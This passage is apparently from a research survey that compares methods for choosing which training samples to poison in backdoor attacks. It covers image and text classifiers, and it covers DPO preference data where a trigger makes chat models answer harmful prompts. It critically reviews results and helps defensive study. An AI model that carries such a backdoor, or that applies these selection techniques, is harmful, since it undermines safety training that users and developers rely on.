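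∇ℓ = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) × ∇z_c

Here p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, y_c is 1 for the target class and 0 for all others, and z_c is the model's raw output for class c. The differences p_c − y_c are available as soon as the model has classified the sample. The factors ∇z_c are costly, because they involve every parameter of the network. Wu and colleagues leave them out and define the representation-distance (RD) score from the differences alone:

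RD(x′) = ‖p(x′) − y‖

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify an image of a truck with the trigger as a bird. If the surrogate gives the image a 90% probability of being a truck and 10% of being a bird, the score is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27. If the probabilities are reversed, the score is about 0.14. Wu and colleagues also explain this geometrically, saying that a poisoned sample far from the target class forces a larger change in the boundary between classes, which leaves a larger region in which the trigger works.

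The size of a sample's gradient indicates how much the sample changes the model, but not in what direction. Two samples with high scores can push the parameters in different directions and partly cancel out. The approximation also assumes that the omitted factors are similar across samples, but the attacker does not check this.

The main advantage is speed. Models learn to recognise most ordinary images within a few epochs, so Wu and colleagues trained each surrogate for only 6. Ten rounds took 60 epochs, compared with 300 for their version of the forgetting count.

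When the surrogate trained for more than 15 epochs, the samples with the highest RD scores did worse than random ones. Wu and colleagues explain that by then the model has fitted the most influential poisoned samples, so their scores have dropped. Forgetting counts, by contrast, are almost useless early in training, because the model has had few chances to forget anything. An attacker who uses the RD score therefore has to know roughly when to stop training the surrogate, and the right moment may differ for another dataset or trigger.

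Wu and colleagues tested how well the score transfers by changing the surrogate's batch size, optimiser and learning rate while the victim's stayed the same. The dataset was CIFAR-10, and both models were ResNet-18. Averaged over five poisoning rates, the ASR was:

- 89.6% for random selection
- 96.1% when the surrogate's settings matched the victim's
- 94.3% with the worst of the six mismatched settings, in which all three differed

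The advantage over random selection thus fell from 6.5 points to 4.7. Individual results are less certain than these averages because the standard deviation between runs was often several points.

The score also helped with point clouds, which represent an object's shape as a set of points in space. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects, it matched forgetting counts with nearly half as many poisoned samples. Both scores were less effective on ScanObject, which contains scans of real indoor objects. Models were also less accurate on ScanObject, and Wu and colleagues suspect that a model extracting few features from the data also tends to miss the trigger.

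### Comparing an image with its triggered copy

FUS, LPS and the RD score all require the attacker to simulate the attack on a surrogate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), who include all four developers of FUS, argue in *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* that this ties the selection to the attacker's own training setup. They ran FUS with one set of image transformations, such as random cropping and flipping, and then attacked victims who used others. In most cases the ASR was lower than when FUS used the victim's own transformations, and changing the architecture or optimiser had a similar effect. FUS still beat random selection in all 54 setups of their main comparison on CIFAR-10.

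Their alternative, the proxy attack-free strategy (PFS), measures how much the trigger changes an image. For an attacker who wants to poison k images, it works as follows:

1. Pass each clean image x and its triggered version x′ through a pretrained image network E, which turns each into a list of numbers (its features).
2. Calculate the similarity s = cos(E(x), E(x′)), which is 1 if the two sets of features point in the same direction.
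3. Keep the 10 × k images with the highest similarity.
4. Draw k of them at random and poison them.

The reasoning comes from active learning, a field that studies which unlabelled samples are most worth labelling. The most informative samples tend to lie near the boundary between classes. A clean image and its poisoned copy have different labels, so the model has to draw a boundary between them. If the two are very similar, the boundary has little room, and the model has to rely on the trigger to tell them apart.

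This argument works best when the clean original stays in the training set, as in the version of the attack that Sun and colleagues describe. If the attacker replaces the original with the poisoned copy, the model isn't trained to separate the two, although the training set will usually still contain similar clean images.

Sun and colleagues also give a theorem for an idealised model, a form of kernel regression that predicts by comparing an input with the training samples. If images are uniformly distributed, the model's confidence in the target label rises when poisoned samples are close to their clean originals and to the triggered test images. They argue that the second condition favours diversity, since the poison set then has to resemble the test images as a whole. Photographs are far from uniformly distributed, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

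In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images, which they selected in several ways. The 500 with the highest similarity gave a much higher ASR than the 500 with the lowest, but both did worse than a random draw. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 most similar images beat random selection. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with their curvature measure γ. Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of variety among the most similar images, which formed tight groups when they plotted the features. They conclude that similarity can be used to filter out ineffective samples, but that more similar samples are not always more effective.

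The size of the pool in step 3 controls the balance. If the pool is barely larger than k, the selected images are too alike. If it approaches the size of the whole dataset, PFS becomes random selection.

On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues combined three triggers, three architectures and six sets of transformations. PFS beat random selection in all 54 setups:

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Average gain on CIFAR-10 | Average gain on Tiny-ImageNet |
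|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1% | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| Blended picture | 1% | 7.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Optimised pattern | 0.5% | 6.6 points | 7.2 points |

The gains for Tiny-ImageNet follow from the averages in the paper's results table, but its text gives figures one point higher for the first two triggers, probably by mistake. In the CIFAR-10 table, the results for random selection, PFS and FUS on the blended trigger with colour changes are identical to three decimal places in all three architectures, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out the duplicates would not change the overall pattern of results.

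The attacker needs the training images, the trigger and a feature extractor. In most of these experiments, Sun and colleagues trained the extractor on the clean version of the same dataset. A standard extractor trained on ImageNet also improved considerably on random selection, so an attacker may not have to train anything. Scoring CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on a single GPU, or 562 seconds including training the extractor, while FUS took 9,150 seconds.

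### Image detail and influence

Yang and colleagues describe two more recent methods. High-frequency energy screening (HFE), by Xun and colleagues (2024), scores an image by its high-frequency energy, which is roughly the amount of fine detail, such as sharp edges and texture. Because HFE requires no surrogate trained on the victim's task, it is, like PFS, one of the methods that need less computation.

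Influence-based selection (IFS), by Wei and colleagues (2025), estimates how much each candidate would affect the risk that the backdoor takes hold. Influence estimates in general predict how a change to the training data would change a trained model, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues use a simple estimate of this kind in their own analysis, and it shows what the approach adds. Let q be the gradient of the model's preference for the target class on some triggered test image. The estimated effect of poisoning candidate i is:

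A(i) = −q · [∇ℓ(f(x′_i), t) − ∇ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)]

The term in brackets is the change in the training gradient when the attacker replaces the clean image with its poisoned version. A(i) is positive if this change moves the model towards the target class on the test image, and negative if it moves the model away. The RD score doesn't distinguish between these directions, so it would rate a sample highly for changing the model a lot, even if the change didn't help the backdoor.

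However, the attacker has to compute gradients through a network for every candidate. The estimate is also accurate only for small changes around one set of parameters, but a victim's parameters change substantially over a full training run.

### Poisoned preference pairs for language models

Developers often train chat models on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one that an annotator has marked as chosen and one marked as rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without a separate model that scores responses. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed copy of the model from before this training.

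Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, studied an attacker who poisons preference data. For a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to the end of the prompt and swaps the two labels, so that the harmful response counts as the chosen one. The attacker wants the model to give harmful answers on any topic when the trigger is present and to refuse otherwise. In the non-backdoor version, the attacker only swaps labels, to make the model more harmful in general.

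To select pairs, the attacker first trains a model π with DPO on the clean data. For a prompt x with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the score is:

S = β × log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β × log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)]

Here π₀ is the fixed copy, and β controls how far training may move the model from it. The score is high if training on clean data has taught the model to strongly favour the chosen response. The attacker poisons the pairs with the highest scores.

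The pairs that the model has learned best are good candidates for poisoning because of how the DPO gradient weights them. Each pair has a weight of σ(−S), where S is its score and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A pair with a high score gets a weight near 0, because the model already ranks its responses correctly. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of S, so the weight becomes σ(S), which is near 1. The highest-scoring pairs therefore affect training least when clean and most when poisoned. At the start of the victim's training, π and π₀ are the same and every weight is one half, so these differences appear only as the model learns from the remaining clean pairs.

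Pathmanathan and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) on 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness published by Anthropic, then tested them on 200 prompts. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They also trained a reward model on the clean preferences and measured how much worse the responses scored when the trigger was present. They did not report an attack success rate.

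#### Results with a trigger

After five epochs, Llama 2 received the following average ratings from GPT-4:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random selection | Selection by DPO score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

As with LPS, selection made no difference at the smallest poisoning budget. But poisoning a selected 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was roughly as effective as poisoning a random 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that selection reduces the share of the data an attacker needs to poison from 4–5% to 0.5%.

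The reward model gives a less impressive result. The longer version of the study, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024), also covers the other two models. The table below shows how much the reward model's score worsened with the trigger after five epochs, so higher values mean a stronger backdoor:

| Model | Random, 0.5% | Selected, 0.5% | Selected, 1% | Random, 4% | Random, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
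| Llama 2 | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

On this measure, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs did not match poisoning a random 4% in any of the three models. Selecting 1% came close in Llama 2 and Gemma and did better in Mistral. A fourfold reduction in poisoned pairs is therefore better supported than an eightfold one. The measurements are also noisy. In the GPT-4 ratings, random selection scored half a point lower at 5% than at 4%, although more poison should not weaken the attack.

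#### Results without a trigger

Selection helped less when the attacker only swapped labels, without adding a trigger. In experiments with Mistral, poisoning 25% of the pairs, selected by DPO score, had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random. But 25% of this dataset is still more than 10,000 pairs, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. Even a backdoor attack with randomly chosen pairs did better than a selected attack without a trigger. Without a trigger, the swapped pairs directly contradict the clean ones, and the model has no pattern that would let it learn both.

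#### Refinements and limits

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried two refinements, and neither helped reliably. The first ranked pairs by how closely their gradients pointed in the average direction, which worked better than random selection but worse than the DPO score. The second used this ranking to narrow down a larger set of high-scoring pairs, which weakened the attack on Mistral at 0.5% and 1% and made little difference at 4%.

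They also grouped the high-scoring prompts by meaning and drew evenly from each group, in case the top of the ranking contained too many prompts about the same kind of harm. At 0.5%, this changed the reward-model result for Mistral from 1.62 to between 1.73 and 1.87. At 1%, it lowered the result from 4.57 to about 4.3. Apparently, either the lack of variety that weakened the extreme rankings of images mattered little here, or grouping by meaning was the wrong way to correct it.

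Whether selection helps may also depend on the training method. Rando and Tramèr had earlier poisoned a two-stage process, in which developers train a reward model and then train the language model to maximize its reward. Choosing the pairs whose two responses differed most in reward did not make that attack more efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the extra stage protects the model. If so, an attacker would need to know the victim's training method to judge whether selection is worthwhile.

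### Whether the scores select the same samples

If all these scores were estimates of the same underlying quantity, they should agree about which samples are best. They define a good candidate in the following ways:

| Score | A candidate scores high if | Calculated from triggered samples |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting count (FUS) | The surrogate learns it and forgets it repeatedly | Yes |
| Loss difference (LPS) | The surrogate recognises the clean version but does not respond to the trigger | Yes |
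| RD score | A briefly trained surrogate gives the target class a low probability | Yes |
| Similarity (PFS) | The trigger barely changes its features | Yes |
| DPO score | A model trained on clean data strongly favours the chosen response | No |

LPS, the RD score and PFS probably overlap in the samples they favor. If the trigger barely changes an image's features, a half-trained surrogate will usually still assign the triggered version to its original class, so both the loss for the target label and the distance from it are high. The DPO score works similarly, finding pairs for which the clean model is most confident of the opposite answer.

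Forgetting counts fit this pattern less well. Sun and colleagues found that images selected by FUS were more similar to their triggered versions than random images were to theirs, which partly agrees with PFS. But when the target was "automobile", FUS selected an unusually large number of trucks. A surrogate is likely to give a truck some probability of being an automobile, which would lower the truck's RD score.

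Zhu and colleagues compared FUS and LPS more directly. On Tiny-ImageNet, the images that LPS selected mostly showed clear, easily recognisable objects. Images within each class also resembled one another more than those selected by FUS, and FUS left some classes out. They then counted forgetting events while the victim model trained, and reported that models generalised better from poisoned samples with few forgetting events, which is nearly the opposite of the idea behind FUS.

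Both results can be true, because Xia and colleagues compared samples within one poison set, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared different sets. A model may retain each sample more easily when the rest of the set resembles it, as in the sets from LPS, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean that the sample contributes little.

Sun and colleagues also ran FUS on the pool of images that PFS kept in its third step. With the blended trigger on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 as the victim, PFS averaged 90.6%, FUS 89.1%, and the combination 93.5%. The combination gave the best result in 51 of the 54 setups on CIFAR-10 and in 34 of 54 on Tiny-ImageNet. This suggests that the scores contain different information, since narrowing the pool first would have helped little if FUS already selected the images that PFS keeps.

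The same score can select different samples when the attacker computes it with a different model. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 0.5% of preference pairs for their three language models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of these pairs, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker therefore cannot assume that the top-ranked pairs for one model are the best pairs for another.

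This evidence suggests that an attacker can roughly estimate a sample's contribution before the victim trains. Several scores beat random selection, so an attacker can use them to find better-than-average samples, but none has been shown to find the best ones. For similarity and curvature, the samples at the very top of the ranking did worse than a random draw, and the RD score fails if the surrogate trains for too long. There may be many good poison sets with few samples in common, so different scores could succeed by finding different sets.

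### Whether a selection works for another trigger

Four of the five scores in the table use triggered samples, so the ranking of samples can change with the trigger. Wu and colleagues call the RD score trigger-agnostic, but this can only mean that the method accepts any trigger. The score depends on the surrogate's response to a triggered image, which may change with the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues state that samples selected for one attack may not suit another, but do not test this. The more direct evidence still comes from Li and colleagues, whose FUS selections transferred well between some triggers and poorly between others.

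An attacker can quickly repeat the selection for a new trigger with the methods that need less computation. With PFS, for example, the attacker can keep the same feature extractor and score the images again in seconds.

The DPO score avoids the problem because the attacker calculates it from clean pairs before adding any trigger. The attacker can use the same ranking for every trigger, and it also helped when there was no trigger. Yang and colleagues likewise select images by comparing only the features of clean images. This kind of selection cannot take advantage of how a particular trigger interacts with an image, but an attacker can make it once and reuse it.

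## Selection when the labels must stay correct

A clean-label attacker has to choose among samples that already belong to the target class. In the bird example, that leaves 5,000 photographs instead of 45,000. Several groups argue that selection matters more under this restriction.

### Why correct labels weaken the attack

Clean-label attacks are weaker because a model can recognise a sparrow as a bird without the trigger. If the attacker relabels a truck as "bird", the model can fit that label only by using the trigger or memorising the picture.

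In one training step, a sample's gradient raises the model's output for the target class in proportion to 1 − p_t, where p_t is the probability that the model already gives to that class. If p_t is 0.99 for the sparrow and 0.01 for the relabelled truck, the factors are 0.01 and 0.99, so the truck does about 99 times as much to connect the trigger with "bird". The difference is much smaller at the start of training, when the model cannot yet recognise birds and every sample has a factor of about 0.9. This early phase may be why clean-label attacks work at all with random samples.

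Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether a review is positive. For clean-label attacks, they usually added the trigger to 5% of the positive reviews. For dirty-label attacks, they added it to only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews and changed the labels of those reviews to positive. The share of the class they poisoned was therefore 10 to 25 times smaller in dirty-label attacks.

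They chose these rates for their experiments, and the rates are not necessarily the smallest that would have worked. On SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the 5% clean-label rate came to 181 samples, and the dirty-label rates would come to about 7 to 17. The 181 clean-label samples gave an ASR of 99.2% when the trigger was at the end of the text, so fewer might have been enough.

### The argument for hard samples

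*Wicked Oddities* (Ngoc-Hieu Nguyen et al., 2025) attributes the advantage of dirty-label attacks to their samples, which mostly come from other classes and so have features that do not match the target label. Some samples that do belong to the target class also look unlike the rest of it. If the attacker adds the trigger to these, the model cannot rely on the usual features to classify them and is more likely to learn the trigger.

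By this argument, attackers have much the same aim in both kinds of attack, to find samples for which the model gives a low probability to the label in the poisoned data. In dirty-label attacks, LPS and the DPO score favour samples that a model recognises easily, because the attacker will give them the wrong label. A clean-label attacker keeps the correct label, and so wants samples that the model recognises poorly.

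A mislabelled sample is the extreme case. Suppose an annotator has labelled a photograph of an aeroplane "bird", and a model trained on clean data gives "bird" a probability of 3%. The factor 1 − p_t is then 0.97, almost the same as for a relabelled truck. The attacker gets a dirty-label sample without changing any label, so by this argument the benefit should be large. But the label is visibly wrong, which a clean-label attacker wants to avoid, and strictly speaking the sample is not clean-label.

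An atypical but correctly labelled sample, such as a close-up of an ostrich's head, is less clear-cut. If the model gives "bird" a probability of 20%, the factor is still high, at 0.8, but the model could also learn that a long bare neck means "bird". With a single ostrich this matters little, because the trigger appears in every poisoned image and the neck in only one. If half of the selected images show ostriches, the neck also becomes a useful clue and competes with the trigger. The argument therefore works best if the selected samples are hard for different reasons.

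Nguyen and colleagues tested the main prediction on CIFAR-10, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. They ranked the target-class images with the RD score formula, but applied it to clean images. They then poisoned images at four levels of difficulty, and harder images gave a higher ASR.

They also added selection to Narcissus, an existing clean-label attack that optimises the trigger. With only 25 poisoned images, the ASR was 13.1% for easy images, 56.2% for random ones and 89.7% for hard ones. The hardest images did much better than a random draw, whereas in the dirty-label experiments with curvature and similarity, even the better end of the ranking did worse than random. In this attack, the benefit of choosing hard images therefore outweighed any harm from a lack of variety among them.

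### Gradients, loss and forgetting

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, selected samples from the target class before this argument appeared, and for a different reason. Their attack hides the trigger during training. The poisoned images contain only small changes to the pixels, and the attacker shows the visible patch only to the finished model. To compute the changes, the attacker minimises:

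A = 1 − cos(g_train, g_adv)

Here g_train is the average training gradient of the poisoned images, and g_adv is the gradient that would teach the model to give patched images the target label. If A is small, training on the poisoned images moves the model in nearly the same direction as training on patched images with the wrong label would.

The attacker poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients under a surrogate trained on clean data. Souri and colleagues reason that such images could have more effect once their gradients point in the right direction. Their attack adjusts that direction after selection, unlike an attack that relies on the RD score. Selecting by gradient size probably favours hard samples too, because a large 1 − p_t tends to produce a large gradient.

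Their ablation, which adds parts of the method separately, measured selection with and without retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data. The attacker poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and the victim used the same architecture as the surrogate:

| | Random images | Images with the largest gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained once | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Surrogate retrained several times | 59.4% | 85.3% |

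Selection added 30 points in the first case and 26 in the second, well beyond the reported uncertainty of about 5 or 6 points. But a large gradient is not enough to make an image useful, since the ASR was only 41.9% when the attacker took the images with the largest gradients from all classes instead of just the target class.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues proposed selecting clean-label samples by their loss, gradient norm or number of forgetting events. The attacker trains a surrogate once on the clean dataset, scores every sample in the target class and poisons those with the highest scores. Because this training involves no trigger, the attacker can use the ranking with any trigger. FUS instead counts how often a surrogate forgets samples that already contain the trigger.

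Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, compared the three criteria with random selection. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the ASR was:

| Selection | Patch | Blended picture | Faint colour change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.2% |
| Highest loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 47.9% |
| Largest gradient | 52.6% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
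| Most forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% | 78.1% |

Selecting samples by forgetting events worked best with all three triggers. Forgetting events may be more reliable because they summarise a whole training run, while the loss and the gradient describe the surrogate at one moment. The largest gain, in the last column, was for a trigger that hardly works with randomly selected samples.

The ranking of the criteria is less certain on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each. When the attacker poisoned 100 images with the patch, forgetting events reached 59.4% and the gradient norm 25.3%, compared with 7.5% for random selection. With 250 images, half of the target class, the gradient norm was slightly ahead, at 82.0% against 79.7%. Selection has less influence when the attacker uses half of the candidates.

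Nguyen and colleagues also tested the loss criterion on CIFAR-10 and found a much larger gain with a patch, from 45.0% to 87.6%. Both groups poisoned 500 images, so the difference must come from other parts of the setup, such as the design of the patch.

### An attacker who sees only one class

All of these criteria require a surrogate trained on every class. Nguyen and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies the data for a single class and does not know the other classes, the victim's model or the training procedure. For example, a developer might collect plant photographs from suppliers in different countries, each responsible for a local species. The attacker still has to find out which samples will be hard.

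Their first method uses a publicly available, pretrained image network to find images that look unusual for their class. Let z_i be the features that the network extracts from image x_i. The distance between two images, and the score of an image x, are:

d(x_i, x_j) = 1 − cos(z_i, z_j)

s(x) = the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours in the target class

The attacker poisons the images with the highest scores. The method requires no training, and its scores correlate moderately (0.50) with the difficulty measured by a model trained on all the classes.

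The second method replaces the missing classes with unrelated images. The attacker trains a surrogate model to distinguish the target class from images in another dataset, then poisons the target-class images with the highest loss. The unrelated images can keep their own labels or form a single "other" class.

Nguyen and colleagues compared these methods with random selection on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the ASR with 10% of the target class poisoned, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10 and 150 on GTSRB:

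| Selection | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blended | CIFAR-10, wave | GTSRB, patch | GTSRB, blended | GTSRB, wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0% | 37.6% | 60.5% | 5.8% | 41.5% | 48.1% |
| Network pretrained without labels | 91.7% | 52.9% | 80.6% | 10.9% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| Network pretrained with labels | 92.1% | 60.9% | 85.4% | 8.5% | 47.9% | 56.1% |
| Unrelated images, own labels | 81.3% | 56.9% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 43.2% | 47.6% |
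| Unrelated images, one class | 80.8% | 57.3% | 79.1% | 6.2% | 50.1% | 51.7% |

On CIFAR-10, every method beat random selection by at least 15 points, and clean accuracy stayed within about half a point. The gains on GTSRB were much smaller, and the patch attack failed with every method. Nguyen and colleagues describe the GTSRB improvements as consistent, but using unrelated images with their own labels was sometimes worse than random selection. When the victim used a different architecture, VGG19, this method reached 20.2% with the blended trigger, compared with 26.4% for random selection.

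They report that Gao and colleagues' loss criterion, which needs access to all the classes, does not outperform their own method. The figures support this for the patch and the wave pattern. For the blended trigger, they report 66.5% for the pretrained network, but that result comes from an attack with twice as many poisoned images. With equal numbers of poisoned images, the pretrained network reached 52.9% and the loss criterion 58.2%. Access to the other classes therefore helped with one of the three triggers.

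The method still helped with even less data. When an attacker had only a random fifth of the target class (1,000 images) and poisoned 250 of them with the wave pattern, the ASR was 68.9%, compared with 45.3% for random selection. The selected images also worked against a vision transformer, a different type of architecture from the network used to select them. Selection raised the ASR with the patch on that model from 11.3% to 47.2%.

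The benefit of selection varied widely with the target class. Nguyen and colleagues used the wave pattern to attack four GTSRB classes of different sizes. Selection raised the ASR from 1.7% to 24.4% for one class, but only from 43.9% to 44.7% for another.

The number of neighbours k had only a modest effect. The ASR was 82.4% with k = 5, 80.6% with the default of 50, 77.3% with k = 5,000 and 74.8% with k = 10,000. The class has only 5,000 images, so the last two settings should select the same ones, and the gap between their results gives a rough idea of the variation between runs.

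### Three rules for text

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, apply the same idea to models that sort texts into two classes. The attacker trains a surrogate on the full training set and records the probability p_t that it gives to the target class for each sample of that class. A value below 0.5 means that the surrogate misclassifies the sample. There are three selection rules:

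- **Minimum** takes the samples with the lowest p_t.
- **Above50** discards all samples below 0.5 and takes the lowest of the rest.
- **Below50** discards all samples above 0.5 and takes the highest of the rest.

Suppose the target class is "positive", the attacker may poison two reviews, and the surrogate gives six positive reviews target-class probabilities of 0.04, 0.30, 0.47, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.98. Minimum selects the reviews at 0.04 and 0.30, Above50 those at 0.55 and 0.80, and Below50 those at 0.47 and 0.30. Minimum selects the reviews that the surrogate gets most wrong, some of which may be mislabelled. Above50 and Below50 are meant to select reviews with probabilities near 0.5.

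Kirci and Gursoy tested the rules with four attacks. Two insert a fixed sentence or a few short words, and two rewrite the text in a particular style or sentence structure. The datasets were SST2, IMDB (longer film reviews) and HateSpeech (hateful and harmless comments). The victim models were three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and an LSTM, an older and smaller type of language model. They used BERT as the surrogate and poisoned 2% of the training set.

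Across all 48 combinations, the average ASR was 42.2% for random selection, 67.7% for Minimum, 55.2% for Above50 and 53.1% for Below50. Minimum had the highest ASR, or tied for it, in 24 combinations. This result is expected under the hard-sample argument, because Minimum selects the samples with the largest 1 − p_t.

The average gain of about 26 points is probably too high. In seven combinations, either random selection or Minimum had an ASR of exactly zero, and the victim's clean accuracy in those runs was 86.0% on HateSpeech or about 50% on SST2. The repeated figure of 86.0% suggests that the model gave every comment the same label, so training had failed and the result says nothing about selection. Random selection accounts for six of these seven runs. Without the seven combinations, the average gain is about 21 points:

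| Victim | Random | Minimum | Gain | Gain without failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.1% | 72.0% | 30 points | 24 points |
| RoBERTa | 19.2% | 61.4% | 42 points | 35 points |
| DistilBERT | 49.3% | 76.0% | 27 points | 27 points |
| LSTM | 58.1% | 61.3% | 3 points | 3 points |

The LSTM hardly benefited, and a mismatch with the BERT surrogate does not seem to be the reason. Kirci and Gursoy also tried other surrogates, using Minimum and the inserted sentence. On IMDB, the ASR in the LSTM was between 16% and 21% with every surrogate, including another LSTM, compared with 13% for random selection. The LSTM's lower accuracy may be a better explanation. More of the ordinary samples are hard for the LSTM, so a random draw already contains many useful ones.

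Selections transferred well among the transformers. On IMDB, the ASR was between 62% and 91% whenever the surrogate and the victim were both transformers, while random selection stayed below 13%. Samples that the LSTM selected gave an ASR of 44% in BERT and 55% in DistilBERT, but only 5% in RoBERTa. An attacker who expects the victim to be a transformer therefore does better with a transformer surrogate, although it need not be the same model as the victim.

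The results for Below50 fit the argument less well. On SST2 with BERT as the victim, it did worse than random selection in all four attacks, although it selects only samples that the surrogate misclassifies. Above50, whose samples are easier, beat random selection in all four. Below50 may have done worse because it had too few candidates. The attacker needs 138 samples on SST2, and the published algorithm does not add others if the surrogate misclassifies fewer than that in the target class.

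Kirci and Gursoy also compared Minimum with BITE, an attack designed for clean labels, on three of the victims. Minimum's ASR, averaged over the four older attacks, was higher than BITE's on IMDB and SST2 but lower on HateSpeech. Simple attacks with selected samples can therefore compete with a specialised method on some tasks.

### Selection together with trigger design

Wu, Sun and colleagues combine selection with changes to the trigger. Their selection method extends the forgetting count by considering which class the surrogate mistakes a sample for. Let n_m(x) be the number of times that the surrogate misclassifies image x as class m, and N_m the total for all images of the target class. In one version, the score is:

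score(x) = Σ_m w_m × n_m(x), where w_m = 1 − log(1 + N_m) / Σ_j log(1 + N_j)

If the surrogate often misclassifies birds as aeroplanes but rarely as trucks, the selection gives more weight to a bird misclassified as a truck. The selected images are then less likely to be hard to classify for the same reason, which addresses the problem with the ostriches.

Other versions replace the logarithm with a function that grows faster, so that common mistakes count for even less. The best version for each trigger reached 82.1% with the patch, 84.9% with the blended picture and 83.9% with the faint colour change, which is 6 to 14 points higher than the plain forgetting count. Picking the best of four versions after seeing the results somewhat overstates how well the method would work for an attacker who has to choose in advance.

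With ten classes, the weights in the logarithmic version average 8/9 and are usually close together. They mainly change the order of images with similar forgetting counts, so some of the 10-point rise in ASR with the patch may be chance.

The second component selects images in which the trigger is hard to see. The third strengthens the trigger in colours to which people are less sensitive. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the combinations gave the following ASR:

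| Components | Patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Selection of hard images | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Stronger trigger | 38.7% | 60.5% |
| Hard images and stronger trigger | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| All three | 77.7% | 77.5% |

For the patch, selecting hard images added 50 points to the ASR, the stronger trigger added 18, and both together added 66. The gains are roughly additive, so selection helps beyond what a stronger trigger achieves. Selecting images that hide the trigger lowered the ASR again because it leaves fewer hard images.

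The exact size of the gain for the patch is uncertain because random selection had an ASR of 20.5% here but 37.2% in the comparison of the three criteria, at the same poisoning rate. With the higher figure as the baseline, selecting hard images would have added 33 points instead of 50.

### Whether selection gains more than in dirty-label attacks

Kirci and Gursoy argue that random selection is good enough for dirty-label attacks and leaves more room for improvement in clean-label ones. They ran no dirty-label attacks, so their experiments don't test this comparison. The best direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used FUS++ for both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. It beat random selection by 7 to 17 points with clean labels and by about 5 with dirty labels.

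Part of this difference arises because random selection already does well in dirty-label attacks. If it reaches 87%, no method can add more than 13 points. It is fairer to compare attacks in which random selection succeeds about half the time:

| Labels | Selection method | Trigger | Poisoned images | Random | Selected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | LPS | Patch | 108 | 62.6% | 76.4% | 14 points |
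| Changed | LPS | Blended | 108 | 50.7% | 64.6% | 14 points |
| Correct | Forgetting events | Blended | 500 | 53.4% | 71.1% | 18 points |
| Correct | Pretrained network | Blended | 500 | 37.6% | 52.9% | 15 points |
| Correct | Pretrained network | Wave | 500 | 60.5% | 80.6% | 20 points |
| Correct | Pretrained network | Patch | 500 | 45.0% | 91.7% | 47 points |

The clean-label gains are still larger, but only by a few points except with the patch. The comparison is rough because the methods and training setups differ.

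Selection also saves more samples in clean-label attacks than in dirty-label ones. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues got about the same ASR with 250 images selected by the pretrained network as with 1,000 random images, and a higher ASR with the patch. This saved about 75% of the samples, while FUS and FUS++ saved at most 65% in dirty-label attacks. The saving was smaller on GTSRB with the blended trigger.

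For images, selection probably improves more on random choice when the labels must stay correct, though by less than the raw differences in ASR suggest. For text, the question is open. Pathmanathan and colleagues swapped the labels of preference pairs, which is closer to a dirty-label attack, and selection still cut the number of poisoned pairs needed to about a quarter.

Selecting which images to poison does not always make up for having to keep their labels correct. With a patch as the trigger, 250 selected clean-label images reached 86%, slightly more than the 82% that Zhu and colleagues measured for 216 random dirty-label images. With a blended picture as the trigger, 500 selected clean-label images reached between 53% and 61% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with pretrained networks, while 108 random dirty-label images were enough for 51%.

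## Choosing a set instead of the best individual samples

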